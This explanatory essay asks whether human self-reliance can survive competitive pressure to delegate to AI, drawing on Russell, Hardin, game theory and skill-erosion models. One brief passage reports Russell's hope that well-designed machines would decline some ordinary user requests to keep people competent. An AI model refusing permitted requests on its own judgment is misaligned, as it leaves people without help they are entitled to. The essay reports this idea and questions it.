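# Whether voluntary self-reliance can survive competitive pressure to delegate to AI

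## The argument that self-reliance loses to competition

In writing about artificial intelligence, enfeeblement is the loss of human skill and of people's ability to govern themselves through growing dependence on machines. It can happen even when the machines work well, as people hand over one task after another, stop practising, and eventually can no longer take the tasks back.

Delegation means letting an AI system do a task or make a decision that a person otherwise would. According to the working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), when the system is an agent, the user supplies a goal and some constraints, and the system works out the means. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, names a destination and leaves every turn and split-second braking decision to the car. Not having to give instructions at each junction is convenient, but the passenger gives up some control. Much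 of what people call skill lies in choosing the means, so the passenger also stops exercising that skill.

Self-reliance is the habit of keeping and using the ability to do a task without AI when AI is available. Some writers hope that a culture that prizes self-reliance could hold off enfeeblement. The objection is that workers, firms and states that decline AI will lose to competitors that accept it.

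### A cultural remedy

The best-known statement of this argument is in *Human Compatible* (2019), by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By his rough count, more than a hundred billion people have lived, and they have spent about a trillion person-years learning and teaching what civilisation needs in order to continue. Until now, that knowledge survived only because each generation relearned it. Once machines can hold it and use it to run things, the practical incentive to pass it on disappears, and Russell thinks the process would be very hard to reverse. He calls this a tragedy of the commons, because years of arduous study to acquire knowledge that machines already hold may look pointless to any one person, but if everyone reasons that way, humanity loses its autonomy.

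Russell proposes a cultural remedy rather than a technical one. He wants a movement that turns people's ideals "towards autonomy, agency, and ability" and away from self-indulgence and dependency, like a modern version of Sparta's military ethos. A cultural remedy, as the term is used here, would prevent enfeeblement by changing what people value through education, example and social approval. Russell writes of engineering human preferences on a global scale and radically changing how society works, and he suspects that people might need help from superintelligent machines to do it. He does not say what the radical changes would be, although much of his proposal depends on them.

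In the 80,000 Hours interview *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe and a new approach*, Russell explained why he doubts that the existing culture of esteem for competence will last by itself. He thinks this esteem, which schools show through grades and academies through Nobel prizes, exists mostly because it was useful, though one could also trace it back to the Enlightenment. People did their trillion years of learning "because you have to", since otherwise things fall apart. Once the esteem stops being useful, he expects it to decay very rapidly unless people take steps to prevent that.

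That observation is hard to reconcile with his own remedy. If people came to admire skill because they needed it, a movement to preserve that admiration loses its main support once the need is gone. The movement could still survive. People still train for marathons although cars are faster, but they do it in their spare time, and their living doesn't depend on running instead of driving.

Russell also hopes that well-designed machines would decline some requests, much as a parent at some point stops tying a child's shoelaces. He acknowledges that short-sighted, lazy humans may disagree with the machine. A company selling such an assistant will also face competition from a rival whose assistant does what users ask.

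Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, regards the cultural remedy as a helpful start that misidentifies what is most at risk. Rousse argues that the deeper loss is the capacity to care, which means noticing that something matters, putting it into words, committing to it without guarantees, and coordinating with other people around it. These abilities need practice, and a system that drafts every message and settles every ambiguity takes away the occasions to practise them. Rousse therefore wants designers to build systems that leave this work to the user, whereas current systems overwhelmingly cater to the immediate request. That would move the burden of restraint from users to designers, who also face competition.

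### Four premises and a conclusion

The complaint against the cultural remedy is that it urges people to act in a certain way without changing what they lose by doing so. The full argument has four premises.

1. The advantage premise: those who delegate to AI outperform those who do not.
2. The selection premise: those who perform better displace the others, or the others copy them.
3. The erosion premise: delegating a task wears down the skill needed to do it unaided.
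4. The no-agreement premise: competitors cannot make and enforce an agreement to hold back.

The conclusion is that exhortation alone will fail to preserve self-reliance.

The advantage and selection premises together explain why delegation spreads. The erosion premise adds that people lose the ability to do the work themselves; without it, everyone could use AI routinely and still cope when it failed. The no-agreement premise rules out the obvious solution, which is for people to agree to limit delegation. All four are factual claims, and each can be true in one trade and false in another. Researchers can use models to estimate how fast a population loses skill, and labour data to check whether workers who decline AI lose their jobs.

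People who make the argument tend to shift between two versions of it. The strong version says that no self-reliance survives anywhere. One lasting holdout (a person, firm or state that works without AI while most of its competitors use it) would refute it. The weak version says that self-reliance survives only at the margin, where competition is slack, or under enforced rules. This is much harder to refute, because a counterexample would have to be widespread, occur in a field where people compete hard, and be sustained only by shared esteem. Even the weak version would undermine Russell's goal, since he wants the human race to stay competent and not just a few enthusiasts.

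### Where the argument comes from

The oldest part of this argument comes from ecology. Garrett Hardin's *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale. The overgrazing does about as much harm as he gains, but he bears only a fraction of it because all the herdsmen share it. Every herdsman reasons the same way, so they all keep adding animals until the pasture fails.

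Hardin then argued, under the heading "Conscience Is Self-Eliminating", that asking people to restrain themselves out of conscience is self-defeating. He took the reasoning from Charles Galton Darwin and used family size as his example. People vary in how they respond to a plea to have fewer children. Those who ignore it leave more descendants, who inherit their parents' attitude, so fewer people heed the plea with each generation. Hardin held that the argument works whether the attitude passes through genes or upbringing, and that it applies whenever society asks someone who is exploiting a commons to stop for the general good. He added that such appeals also do psychological harm, because the person who hears one receives two conflicting messages, that others will condemn them if they refuse and will privately think them a simpleton if they comply. An employee whose colleagues praise unaided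 work but run everything through a chatbot would be in a similar position.

Later birth rates have weakened the example. In most rich countries they have fallen below replacement level without any law against large families, although Darwin had allowed hundreds of generations for the effect. Children do not copy their parents' attitudes faithfully enough, and the costs of raising them changed. Firms, however, compete over shorter periods, and Hardin later described a faster way for restraint to disappear. In Econlib's *The Tragedy of the Commons*, an encyclopedia entry, he wrote of a commons full of "angels" and one "nonangel", who gains a competitive advantage by pursuing its own interest. Some of the angels notice that they are losing out and give up their restraint. Restraint can therefore disappear through copying, without anyone dying out or going bankrupt.

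Hardin's remedy was "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", through measures such as parking meters and taxes, which leave people free to choose but make one of the choices expensive. He pointed out that people accept compulsory taxes because voluntary ones would favour those without a conscience. He thus accepted something like the first three premises and rejected the fourth.

Military–economic adaptationism, a theory of technological change, applies the same logic to whole societies. It holds that economic and military competition confine the development of technology, and of the institutions around it, to a narrow set of paths, whatever the people involved would prefer. The theory leaves room for choice at a smaller scale. People in a single workshop or village may decide quite freely what a machine is for, even though hardly any choice is visible among rival nations over a century.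 If the theory is right, a community that keeps its skills is weak evidence that a great power could do the same.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) applies this reasoning to AI. As AI systems come to do more tasks faster and more cheaply than people, companies that choose not to adopt them would probably lose out, just as a clothing company with manual looms could not keep up with one that had industrial looms. In the paper's account, society's problems then become faster and more complex, people give up more functions out of convenience, and eventually the only workable response to the problems AI adds is to rely on AI still more. By then, few people have a reason to learn anything difficult. The loom comparison is apt, but it fits only the weak version of the argument, because hand weaving survives. In Britain, a 1993 Act of Parliament reserves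 the name Harris Tweed for cloth that islanders of the Outer Hebrides weave by hand at home, so their weaving has both a niche market and legal protection.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) states the selection premise most bluntly. It argues that economies, states and cultures have served human interests largely because they could not run without human participation. As machine alternatives become more competitive, decision-makers at every level will feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and those who resist will eventually lose their places to those who do not. This is a forecast based on incentives, and it gives no date. But the paper adds two mechanisms that are absent from the pasture example.

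One mechanism is anticipatory disinvestment. Firms and individuals stop paying for training in a task once they expect a machine to take it over, which may be years before the machine can do so. Skills can therefore decline before the task is delegated, and the shortage of trained people then becomes a reason to automate. The other mechanism could make agreement harder to reach. Companies that profit from replacing people can spend some of the profit on shaping policy and public opinion. A movement for self-reliance that hoped to win by changing the culture would then face paid opposition as well as indifference.

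Few of these writers hold the no-agreement premise in its absolute form. Hendrycks and colleagues call for regulation and international coordination, which would be pointless if competitors could never bind themselves. Kulveit and colleagues are more pessimistic and think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. The full argument combines premises from different writers, and this fourth premise has the least support among those who supply the others.

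### A game with two firms

An example shows how the premises fit together. Two engineering firms compete for the same clients. Each can either keep up unaided practice, where its staff do the calculations themselves and so stay able to do them, or delegate the calculations to AI. The numbers are invented and stand for yearly profit.

| | Firm B keeps practice | Firm B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps practice | A 10, B 10 | A 6, B 12 |
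| Firm A delegates | A 12, B 6 | A 8, B 8 |

When only one firm delegates, it underbids the other and takes clients from it. When both delegate, each ends up with 8, because neither has an edge, price competition passes the savings to clients, and both have lost staff who could catch the AI's mistakes.

If firm B stays self-reliant, firm A earns 10 by doing the same and 12 by delegating to AI. If B delegates, A earns 6 by staying self-reliant and 8 by delegating. A therefore earns 2 more by delegating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both firms delegate and earn 8 each, although they would have earned 10 each if both had stayed self-reliant. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

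A cultural movement might praise firms that hold back from delegating. If the praise neither brings them clients nor drives clients away from firms that delegate, the payoffs in the table stay the same, and so does the outcome. Even if the firms sincerely agree with the movement, each would still be 2 worse off for acting on it.

Suppose instead that A's owner takes the praise to heart and values a clear conscience at 3. This owner holds back even against a delegating rival, because 6 in profit plus 3 in satisfaction is more than the 8 from delegating. But the firm still earns only 6, while the rival has 12 to spend on salaries and lower bids. This is how Hardin's self-eliminating conscience works in a market. The appeal persuades the owners it reaches, and over time fewer of them remain in business.

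A penalty works differently. If any firm that delegates is charged 3, the lone delegator's payoff falls from 12 to 9, and the payoff to each firm when both delegate falls from 8 to 5. Holding back is now better whatever the rival does, since it earns 10 rather than 9 if the rival holds back and 6 rather than 5 if the rival delegates. Both firms therefore hold back, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 has this effect, because delegating gains a firm 2 in either case. The penalty can come from any source, such as a fine, a lost licence or clients who leave. Cultural disapproval also works if it costs a firm more than 2 in lost business, but it is then a penalty rather than just exhortation.

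The penalty has to exceed 2 on average, so if inspectors catch one delegator in four, the fine must exceed 8. The threshold of 2 also assumes that each firm compares only its own options. If survival depends on earning more than a rival, a penalty of 3 is too small, because the delegator still earns 9 and the holdout earns 6. Only a penalty above 6 puts the holdout ahead. A modest fine could therefore deter two firms that care only about their own profit, but fail to protect one of them from a rival willing to give up profit for a while to take the whole market.

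If the 8 were 14, a holdout would still lose, but neither firm would regret the result or welcome a rule. This case may be more realistic when the public, rather than the firms, bears the harm of the firms' lost skill. A rule would then have to come from outside the trade.

### General replies

The economist Thomas Schelling's *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (1973) opens with a 1969 magazine report on why hockey players still would not wear helmets after Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury from a hockey stick. Some were vain, and others feared ridicule or believed a helmet would put them at a disadvantage. One player admitted that this was foolish but said he didn't wear a helmet "because the other guys don't." If the league made helmets compulsory, he said, everyone would wear them and nobody would mind. Green's teammate Don Awrey, shaken by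 seeing the injury, said he would wear one from then on, whatever anybody said, but Schelling noted that Boston television viewers knew he did not.

Awrey's case supports the objection, since it is hard to imagine anyone urging him more strongly than he urged himself. The anonymous player's remark counts against the objection. What people do under competition is poor evidence of what they want. Players who go without helmets may still vote for a rule requiring them, and workers who all use AI might likewise welcome a limit on it.

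A helmet rule was easier to enforce in hockey because the league already had power over every player and anyone could see who wasn't wearing one. Schelling noted that enforcement usually depends on whether one can monitor individual choices or only the total. Delegating desk work to AI looks more like his example of vaccination, where nobody can tell who has had the injection without checking people's arms.

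He also asked how many firms must hold back before they benefit from doing so. In the two-firm game, both must. If the same payoffs apply in a large market where firms meet rivals at random, a firm that holds back earns 6 plus 4 times the share of firms that hold back. Each firm earns 8 if all delegate, so a coalition gains once it includes more than half the market. Firms outside the coalition always earn 2 more than its members, who will resent them and be tempted to leave. Partial agreements can therefore be worth having and still be fragile.

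*Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes communities that managed shared pastures, forests and irrigation canals for centuries without selling them off or relying on a distant government to police them. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule dating from 1517 forbids anyone to send more cows to the summer pasture than they can feed through the winter, and a local official fines those who break it. The lasting arrangements had clear membership, users who watched one another, and penalties that started small and rose with repeat offences. Ostrom also recorded failures. Her cases are the best evidence against the no-agreement premise, and Hardin's later entry partly conceded the point by speaking of an "unmanaged" commons. It is uncertain how far they apply to AI, because Törbel's herders knew each other and could count cows, while a market in software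 or legal advice crosses borders and admits newcomers every week.

State coercion also has problems. Beryl Crowe, replying to Hardin in 1969, described how regulatory agencies usually develop. Public outcry leads to an agency's creation, the public then loses interest, organised interests lobby it, and it eventually draws its staff from the industry it oversees. Such an agency could leave the penalty on the books but let its real value fall below 2.

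Two further replies challenge the evolutionary language. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why Hendrycks, who had argued that natural selection will favour AIs over people, offered no formal model, when biology and economics have so many. Cowen wanted any such model to account for people keeping and recommending the AI systems that please them, and for their ability to write contracts for AIs as they do for employees whose effort they cannot observe. He was disputing the prediction that AIs will turn ruthless, not the claim that holdouts lose. His request for a model is still fair here, because the argument's four sentences are plausible but give no magnitudes, and the result of the game depended on whether a penalty was above or below 2. His point about pleasing systems may even support the objection, because a system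 that people have selected for its pleasantness is easy to rely on.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, answer the same argument from philosophy of biology. Natural selection needs only variation, differences in success, and inheritance, but processes that meet these conditions can be more or less Darwinian. A process is less Darwinian when intelligent agents steer it, as breeders do with livestock, and it can then produce docile animals where blind selection might have favoured fierce ones. They conclude that one should not equate even ruthless market competition with blind selection. Applied to firms, this weakens the selection premise. A manager who foresees that employees will lose skills can pay to maintain them, and that foresight may be enough to preserve the skills if losing them would later hurt the same firm.

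Foresight is not enough to prevent delegation in the two-firm game. Both managers see the whole payoff table, know exactly where they will end up, and delegate anyway. Foresight can show them that they would gain from an agreement, but they would still face the problem of enforcing it.

The practical replies each challenge a different premise. Defenders of niches deny the advantage premise in particular places, arguing that delegators have no lead where clients pay extra for human work or where a community does not measure itself by output. Those who want reserve competence, meaning unaided skill that people keep in practice for use when the machine fails or cannot be trusted, accept delegation but dispute the erosion premise. Regular practice maintains the skill, but it takes time every week and helps only when the reserve is needed, so an organisation that keeps a reserve voluntarily is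 at a disadvantage against one that does not. Binding norms, which are rules of conduct enforced by penalties such as fines, expulsion or the loss of a licence, address the no-agreement premise. They are also the most likely way to make every competitor keep a reserve.

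## A model of skill loss and of the return to unaided work

The two-firm game leaves out time. In it, a firm that began delegating last week earns the same as one that has delegated for ten years, although only the first could go back to doing its own calculations tomorrow. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) models this difference mathematically, using a population whose members lose skill while they use AI and regain it when they stop.

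### People who copy what pays

Everyone in the model does the same kind of task, either unaided or with AI. Each person has a skill s between 0 (no skill left) and 1 (expert), and the payoff from unaided work is s. The payoff from AI-assisted work is b − cx, where b is the benefit of using AI, x is the share of people who use it, and c measures crowding, which is the value that AI-assisted work loses when many people produce similar things with the same tools.

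People's skill s rises towards 1 at the rate λ(1 − s) while they work unaided, and falls towards 0 at the rate λs while they rely on AI. The same constant λ sets the speed of both changes.

From time to time, each person looks at someone else, chosen at random, and may switch to that person's way of working. People are more likely to copy higher earners, but they sometimes copy lower earners too. At the paper's settings, an AI user who earns 0.6 and looks at an unaided beginner who earns nothing will copy the beginner 26% of the time. Copying someone's method doesn't transfer their skill, so an AI user who imitates a master returns to unaided work with whatever skill they have left, and their earnings equal that skill.

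The results depend heavily on the ratio ρ = 2λ/λ_R, where λ is the rate at which skills change and λ_R is the rate at which people reconsider their way of working. For example, if people reconsider about once a week, and five weeks of practice close about 63% of the gap between someone's skill and full expertise, then λ is 0.2 per week, λ_R is 1 per week, and ρ is 0.4. This is Lambiotte's standard case, though measuring time in weeks is only an illustration.

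### Two thresholds

Leave crowding aside for now, so that AI pays b to everyone who uses it.

The model starts with a population of experts who each earn 1. One of them tries AI and earns b. If b is above 1, the others are more likely to copy this person than this person is to give up AI, so AI use spreads. If b is below 1, AI use dies out. How fast skills erode doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody has lost any skill yet.

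The return to unaided work starts from a population in which everyone uses AI and has lost their skill. One person becomes a holdout and earns almost nothing at first. After time t without AI, the holdout's skill is 1 − e^(−λt). Until that skill reaches b, the holdout is more likely to give up than to win a convert. After that, winning a convert is more likely. Every convert also starts with almost no skill and has to rebuild it, so unaided work spreads only if a typical holdout wins more than one convert before giving up. Lambiotte proves that this happens exactly when the holdout's skill, averaged over the whole time spent holding out, exceeds b.

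Under weak selection, earnings barely influence copying, and people copy about half the time whatever they see. Everyone the holdout looks at is an AI user, so the holdout gives up at the rate λ_R/2. In the weekly example, the holdout has a one-in-two chance of giving up each week and lasts two weeks on average. Averaging the skill formula over such spells gives λ/(λ + λ_R/2), which simplifies to ρ/(1 + ρ). For ρ = 0.4, this is 0.4/1.4, or 0.29.

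At the paper's selection strength, the least skilled holdouts give up soonest, so those who remain are more skilled, and the threshold rises to 0.32. Lambiotte checked the threshold by simulating 20 unskilled holdouts among 10,000 AI users. Their chance of winning back more than half the population fell to zero as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

| What AI pays (no crowding, ρ = 0.4) | A population of experts | A population that relies on AI |
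|---|---|---|
| b below 0.32 | keeps working unaided | returns to unaided work |
| b between 0.32 and 1 | keeps working unaided | stays with AI |
| b above 1 | adopts AI | stays with AI |

Without skill erosion, both thresholds would be 1 and there would be no middle row. Within that row, two populations with the same tools and payoffs can end up in opposite states because their histories differ. If b is 0.6, the population that relies on AI earns 0.6 per person when it could earn 1.

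Experts in the middle row, unlike the firms in the two-firm game, have nothing to gain from AI, so they don't need to be urged to avoid it. People who have already lost their skill are the ones in difficulty, and admiration for unaided work doesn't help them through the weeks when they earn almost nothing.

### Relearning, erosion and who holds the skill

In the model so far, skills have grown and eroded at the same speed. When Lambiotte lets the two speeds differ, the threshold of return depends only on the speed of relearning. Doubling that speed raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.49, while a fourfold change in the speed of erosion leaves it unchanged.

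The faster skills erode, the smaller the share of AI users needed to tip a population into dependence. When b is 0.6 and skills have had time to adjust to people's habits, the tipping point is 71% AI users if skills erode at half the standard speed, 59% at the standard speed and 48% at double speed. Lambiotte concludes that training people who go back to unaided work could make a return possible where it otherwise would not be. Tools that keep their users mentally engaged would slow erosion but leave the thresholds unchanged.

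The longer holdouts stick with unaided work, the more skill they recover and the more attractive they become to imitate. A cultural movement could therefore help by persuading people to stay with unaided work for half a year instead of wavering every week. This would raise ρ and with it the threshold of return, though never to 1.

The outcome also depends on who has the skill. Suppose 70% of a population use AI, b is 0.6 and average skill is 0.6. If all the non-users and 43% of the AI users have full skill, and the rest have none, then by Lambiotte's fitted boundary the population returns to unaided work. If instead 30% of the non-users and 73% of the AI users have full skill, average skill is the same but everyone ends up using AI. This is because non-users' skill shows in what they earn, so others copy them, while AI users' skill earns them nothing extra and decays until they return to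 unaided work.

In this example, a unit of skill counts about three times as much if it is held by a non-user rather than an AI user, and about five times as much if skill erodes twice as fast. A profession could therefore score well on a test of unaided ability and still be heading for dependence, if most of the high scorers had already switched to AI.

### How a temporary advantage locks a population in

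Lock-in is a state that persists after the advantage that produced it has gone, because it is hard to leave. Economists usually trace it to money already spent on equipment or training. In Lambiotte's model, adopting AI is free, but someone who stops using it needs time to rebuild the lost skill, and the longer they have used AI, the more time they need.

Lambiotte tests how long a temporary advantage must last to leave a population dependent on AI. The population starts out mostly working unaided, with the benefit of AI at b = 0.6, and people choose at random in 2% of their decisions so that there is always someone to copy. The benefit then doubles to 1.2 for a while, as it might if AI companies sold their services below cost, and falls back to 0.6. When the boost lasts 15 weeks on the illustrative scale, none of the 20 simulated populations stays with AI. At 16 weeks 30% do, and at 17 weeks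 all do. These populations are still dependent when the simulation ends, nearly eight years later on the same scale.

The critical period is 37 weeks if skills erode at a quarter of the standard speed, and 11 weeks if they erode at four times the standard speed. It also lengthens, to about 24 weeks, when people choose at random in only 0.5% of their decisions, because AI use then spreads from fewer early users. This effect of less random choice is the model's most favourable result for a cultural remedy. People who were merely slow to try new tools could keep working unaided until a temporary advantage ended, and so keep their skills without a rule forcing them to. But their reluctance would have to outlast the advantage, and nobody knows beforehand whether an advantage will be temporary.

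### Whether crowding leaves room for non-users

Crowding does not affect the first person to try AI, so experts still adopt it when b exceeds 1. Once everyone uses AI, crowding lowers its benefit from b to b − c, so a population that relies on AI returns to unaided work when b is below c plus the threshold without crowding.

If that sum is less than 1, crowding only narrows the range in which the outcome depends on history. If it is more than 1, there is a range of b in which AI can spread among experts and holdouts can spread among AI users, so the population settles into a stable mixture of the two. For ρ = 0.4 this requires c to exceed 0.68, which means universal use would have to cost each AI user more than two-thirds of an expert's earnings. Less crowding is enough when people keep their habits for longer, so a c of 0.3 is sufficient once ρ exceeds 2.09.

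Suppose ρ is 4, c is 0.6 and b is 1.3. Under weak selection, three-quarters of the population then use AI and a quarter work unaided, and both groups earn 0.85 on average. A minority of non-users can therefore persist even though a lone AI user would earn more than any expert.

The minority lasts, but its members change. If people reconsider every ten weeks, a spell of unaided work in this example averages about 27 weeks before the person goes back to AI and someone else leaves it. Lambiotte also tried a stricter rule under which people copy only those who earn more than they do, apart from occasional random switches. This version produced a persistent core of highly skilled non-users, because people who earn more than the AI users around them have no reason to switch. Committed holdouts therefore do better in a trade where everyone can see who does good work than in one where people follow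 fashion.

Crowding also recreates the prisoner's dilemma of the two-firm game. With b at 1.2 and c at 0.4, the payoffs equal that game's profits divided by ten: a lone AI user earns 1.2, experts earn 1 each when everyone is an expert, and AI users earn 0.8 each when everyone uses AI. With ρ at 0.4, the experts all switch to AI, end up poorer, and cannot return to unaided work.

The lone holdout fares better in Lambiotte's model than in the game. An expert who has never used AI earns 1 however many others use it, because the model assumes that unaided work keeps its value when competitors automate. That assumption is generous for a market where clients can leave.

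### Related models

Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) published a similar model a month earlier in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, though Lambiotte developed his independently. Their model also has two stable states, one with little AI use and high skill and one with heavy use and low skill, provided that the effect of skill loss outweighs crowding. In one of their examples, when the model treats everyone as having the average skill, both states are stable for any AI benefit between 0.33 and 0.92. When it tracks each person's skill separately, with ρ at about 1, the range narrows to between 0.79 and 0.96. People who work unaided stay more skilled than the average, so unaided work remains worth copying for longer.

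The weaker lock-in comes with a more divided population. When ρ is small, people switch back and forth and most have middling skill. When ρ is about 1 or more, skills cluster near the top and bottom of the scale, and a population of experts and dependents can have the same average skill as one in which nearly everybody is fairly competent. Self-reliance then survives only among the experts, which falls short of Russell's goal.

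Frigerio and colleagues also show that more varied AI output can make dependence harder to reverse, because AI users whose work is less alike compete less with each other. In their example, greater variety lowers the benefit level at which a dependent population returns to unaided work from 0.79 to 0.65, but hardly changes the level at which people first adopt AI. If people buy human work mainly because AI work is monotonous, more varied AI output could take that market away.

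This kind of trap can arise without competition. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models a single learner who delegates more whenever the AI performs better than the learner does unaided. Practice raises skill, delegation lets it decay, and the learner ends up either fully skilled or fully dependent. Under the paper's default settings, a learner who starts with the same skill as the AI, 0.5, becomes fully dependent if they initially delegate more than a third of tasks, and fully skilled if they delegate less. Better AI lowers this threshold at every skill level.

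Huang and Vishnoi also prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI may gain from using it at first but eventually does worse than they would have without it. In their simulations, this reversal can come much later when the AI is better, so the harm would take longer to show up in performance data. But the proof's conclusion follows largely from its assumptions that a learner who practises without AI always approaches perfection and that the AI always falls short of it.

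Huang and Vishnoi add a penalty for using AI, which could represent self-control or a training goal that rewards practice. It changes the learner's choices in the same way as making the AI worse, so more learners end up skilled. Because the learner in this model has no rivals, a penalty that is only felt works as well as a real one. Urging people to do without AI might work this way for someone learning a language for pleasure.

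### A capability threshold and a rule of 20%

In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) also assume that learning requires existing skill, so people who have lost most of theirs relearn slowly. They rate human and AI capability on the same scale from 0 to 1. In their simulations, human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80. It falls to 0.59 when AI capability is 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. They place a critical threshold near 0.85, where the decline is steepest, and describe it as a hypothesis derived from the model.

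The figure of 0.85 deserves little weight because the simulated people start with a capability of about 0.8, so an AI at 0.85 already outperforms most of them. When Park and colleagues run the same equations without random noise and start people near full capability, people keep that capability for any AI capability below 1, the same threshold at which Lambiotte's experts adopt AI.

Their claim that the loss is nearly irreversible has a similar weakness. They say that climbing from zero to half of full capability, with AI removed altogether, takes about 2,000 time units. Solving their equation with the values they give yields about 92, because learning speeds up as skill returns. Their own sensitivity analysis gives about 78 for the same setting. Recovery on that scale is slow, but much faster than the centuries they suggest a society might need.

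Park and colleagues also test a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With the AI at 0.90, a share of 20%, or one working day in five, raises final human capability from 0.159 to 0.305. This is 92% more capability, as they report, but still less than a third of full competence. Capability passes 0.5, the level that the paper treats as resilient, only at a share of 40%.

The other models also predict low skill for people who work unaided one day in five. In Lambiotte's equations, when learning and erosion are equally fast, a person's average skill equals the share of time they spend working unaided, which here is 0.2. Huang and Vishnoi's equations give 0.11 at their default rate of decay. The result is sensitive to the speed of relearning. If people relearned four times as fast as they forgot, Lambiotte's equations would give about 0.5. A trade that wanted to set a minimum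 amount of practice would have to measure how fast people relearn and forget its own skills.

### How much the assumptions matter

Lambiotte's model does not include bankruptcy. A holdout who earns nothing continues until they happen to copy someone else, whereas a real firm has to pay wages. With b at 0.6 and the standard speed of learning, a holdout who starts from zero earns less than the AI users for about four and a half weeks. If the skill took years to rebuild, the holdout would need savings or a patron to survive the period of lower earnings. The model therefore overstates the prospects of a return to unaided work wherever low earners are forced out.

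Because the model leaves out bankruptcy, it also makes the cultural remedy look more effective than it is. Suppose esteem for unaided work is worth an extra 0.3 to those who do it, and others count this esteem when deciding whom to copy. Experts would then keep working unaided until b passed 1.3. In the two-firm game, an owner could also hold out for the sake of a clear conscience, but the firm still earned less than its rival. Esteem can preserve a skill much more easily among people with secure incomes, such as tenured academics or amateurs, than among firms that have to win the next contract.

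Copying also takes place across the whole population at once. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) divides people into groups that can learn from each other. In its model, AI that substitutes for people benefits individuals but reduces the variety of ideas the next generation learns from. Groups that use AI to complement their own abilities can then do better over time, and other groups copy them. This helps only if the boundaries between groups slow the spread of substitution until its harm to the group becomes visible.

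The model also assumes that AI gives a master and a beginner the same payoff. Lambiotte relaxes this assumption in an appendix by adding a fraction of the user's skill to the payoff from AI, which makes AI a complement to skill. In a version with mild crowding and some random choice, the range of b in which the outcome depends on history narrows from 0.24 to 0.05 when that fraction is 0.4. Returning to unaided work becomes easier because AI users who have lost their skill get less from AI. But experts also gain more from AI, so they would begin to adopt it while b was still below 1.

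All these models assume that reliance reduces skill, but it doesn't always. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 studies, which found that using calculators in school improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. The pupils kept learning mathematics while they used calculators, so their use was probably closer to engaged practice than to handing over the whole problem.

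The evidence on disuse is stronger. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, draws on an analysis of 53 studies in which people stopped practising a skill. After a year without practice, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, and cognitive skills had decayed faster than physical ones. Krakauer's model of a single user also has a competent state and a dependent one. A user who never learned the task becomes dependent once the tool is available more than about 38% of the time, while the threshold for a well-trained user is about 87%. But Krakauer grades the evidence for two stable states as only moderate and indirect. The direct test would be to increase people's access to a tool, then reduce it, and see whether their skill returned.

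Lambiotte does not fit the model to any data. Park and colleagues estimate rates of forgetting in four fields, including colonoscopy, but each estimate comes from a single observed decline, so it cannot test the shape of the model. They also fit their equations to school mathematics scores from 15 countries, using internet use as a proxy for delegation, and acknowledge that this cannot establish causation.

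Frigerio and colleagues show how to estimate ρ by multiplying 0.69 by the time for which people keep a habit and dividing by the half-life of an unpractised skill. Studies of disuse suggest half-lives of weeks to months. With a half-life of two months, ρ is 0.08 and the weak-selection threshold of return is 0.07 if people keep their habits for about a week. If they keep them for six months, ρ is 2.1 and the threshold is 0.68. Plausible inputs therefore allow anything from a population that almost never returns to unaided work to one that returns quite readily. Even very good data on disuse would not be enough to determine Lambiotte's threshold, because the half-life measures forgetting and the threshold depends on relearning.

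### If AI stays better than experts

The lock-in argument concerns cases where AI is worse than an expert and people cannot return to unaided work. If b stays above 1 and crowding is mild, the outcome no longer depends on history. Experts adopt AI, holdouts fail however quickly they relearn, and the population would reach the same state even if skills never eroded. Better training cannot change this, because the threshold of return is below 1 at any value of ρ.

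Within the model, that outcome is also not a loss. If b is 1.2 and there is no crowding, everyone earns 1.2 instead of 1. Someone would regret it only if they cared about something the payoffs omit, such as what happens when the AI fails, whether anyone can still check its work, or whether people govern themselves. These may be excellent reasons, but a person who acts on them while others don't is like a herdsman on Hardin's pasture who limits his herd while the others keep adding animals.

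A penalty on AI use would still work in the model, but it must be larger if it comes after skills are lost. With b at 1.2, any penalty above 0.2 keeps a population of experts working unaided. Once everyone relies on AI and has lost their skill, the penalty must exceed 0.88, more than four times as much, to bring the payoff from AI below 0.32 and start a return to unaided work at ρ = 0.4.

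## Workers who decline AI

For an individual worker, the selection premise means losing a job or a promotion to someone who uses AI. The polling company Gallup has the most direct evidence on whether this happens. In February 2026 it surveyed more than 23,000 US workers, including 660 who had lost a job and were still unemployed. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Workers Who Rarely Use AI Face Triple the Layoff Risk* (2026), technology workers who used AI at least once a month had a predicted layoff probability of about 6%, compared with 18% for those who used it less often.

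### Layoffs among people who rarely use AI

The gap across all industries was much smaller. James and Pendell, in *U.S. Workers Continue to Report Downsizing*, count anyone who uses AI once a year or less as a non-user. By that definition, 62% of laid-off workers were non-users, compared with 50% of employed people. Non-users were therefore about 1.6 times as likely as users to be in the laid-off group. A gap remained after Gallup adjusted for age, education, type of industry and time since the layoff.

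The technology result comes from fewer than a hundred people, 13% of the laid-off sample, whom Gallup then divided by how often they had used AI. The survey also counted people as laid off only if they were still out of work, so someone who lost a job in October and found another in December appears as employed. Non-users may therefore be overrepresented partly because they take longer to find new work. That would still be a disadvantage of declining AI, but it would not show that non-users are laid off first.

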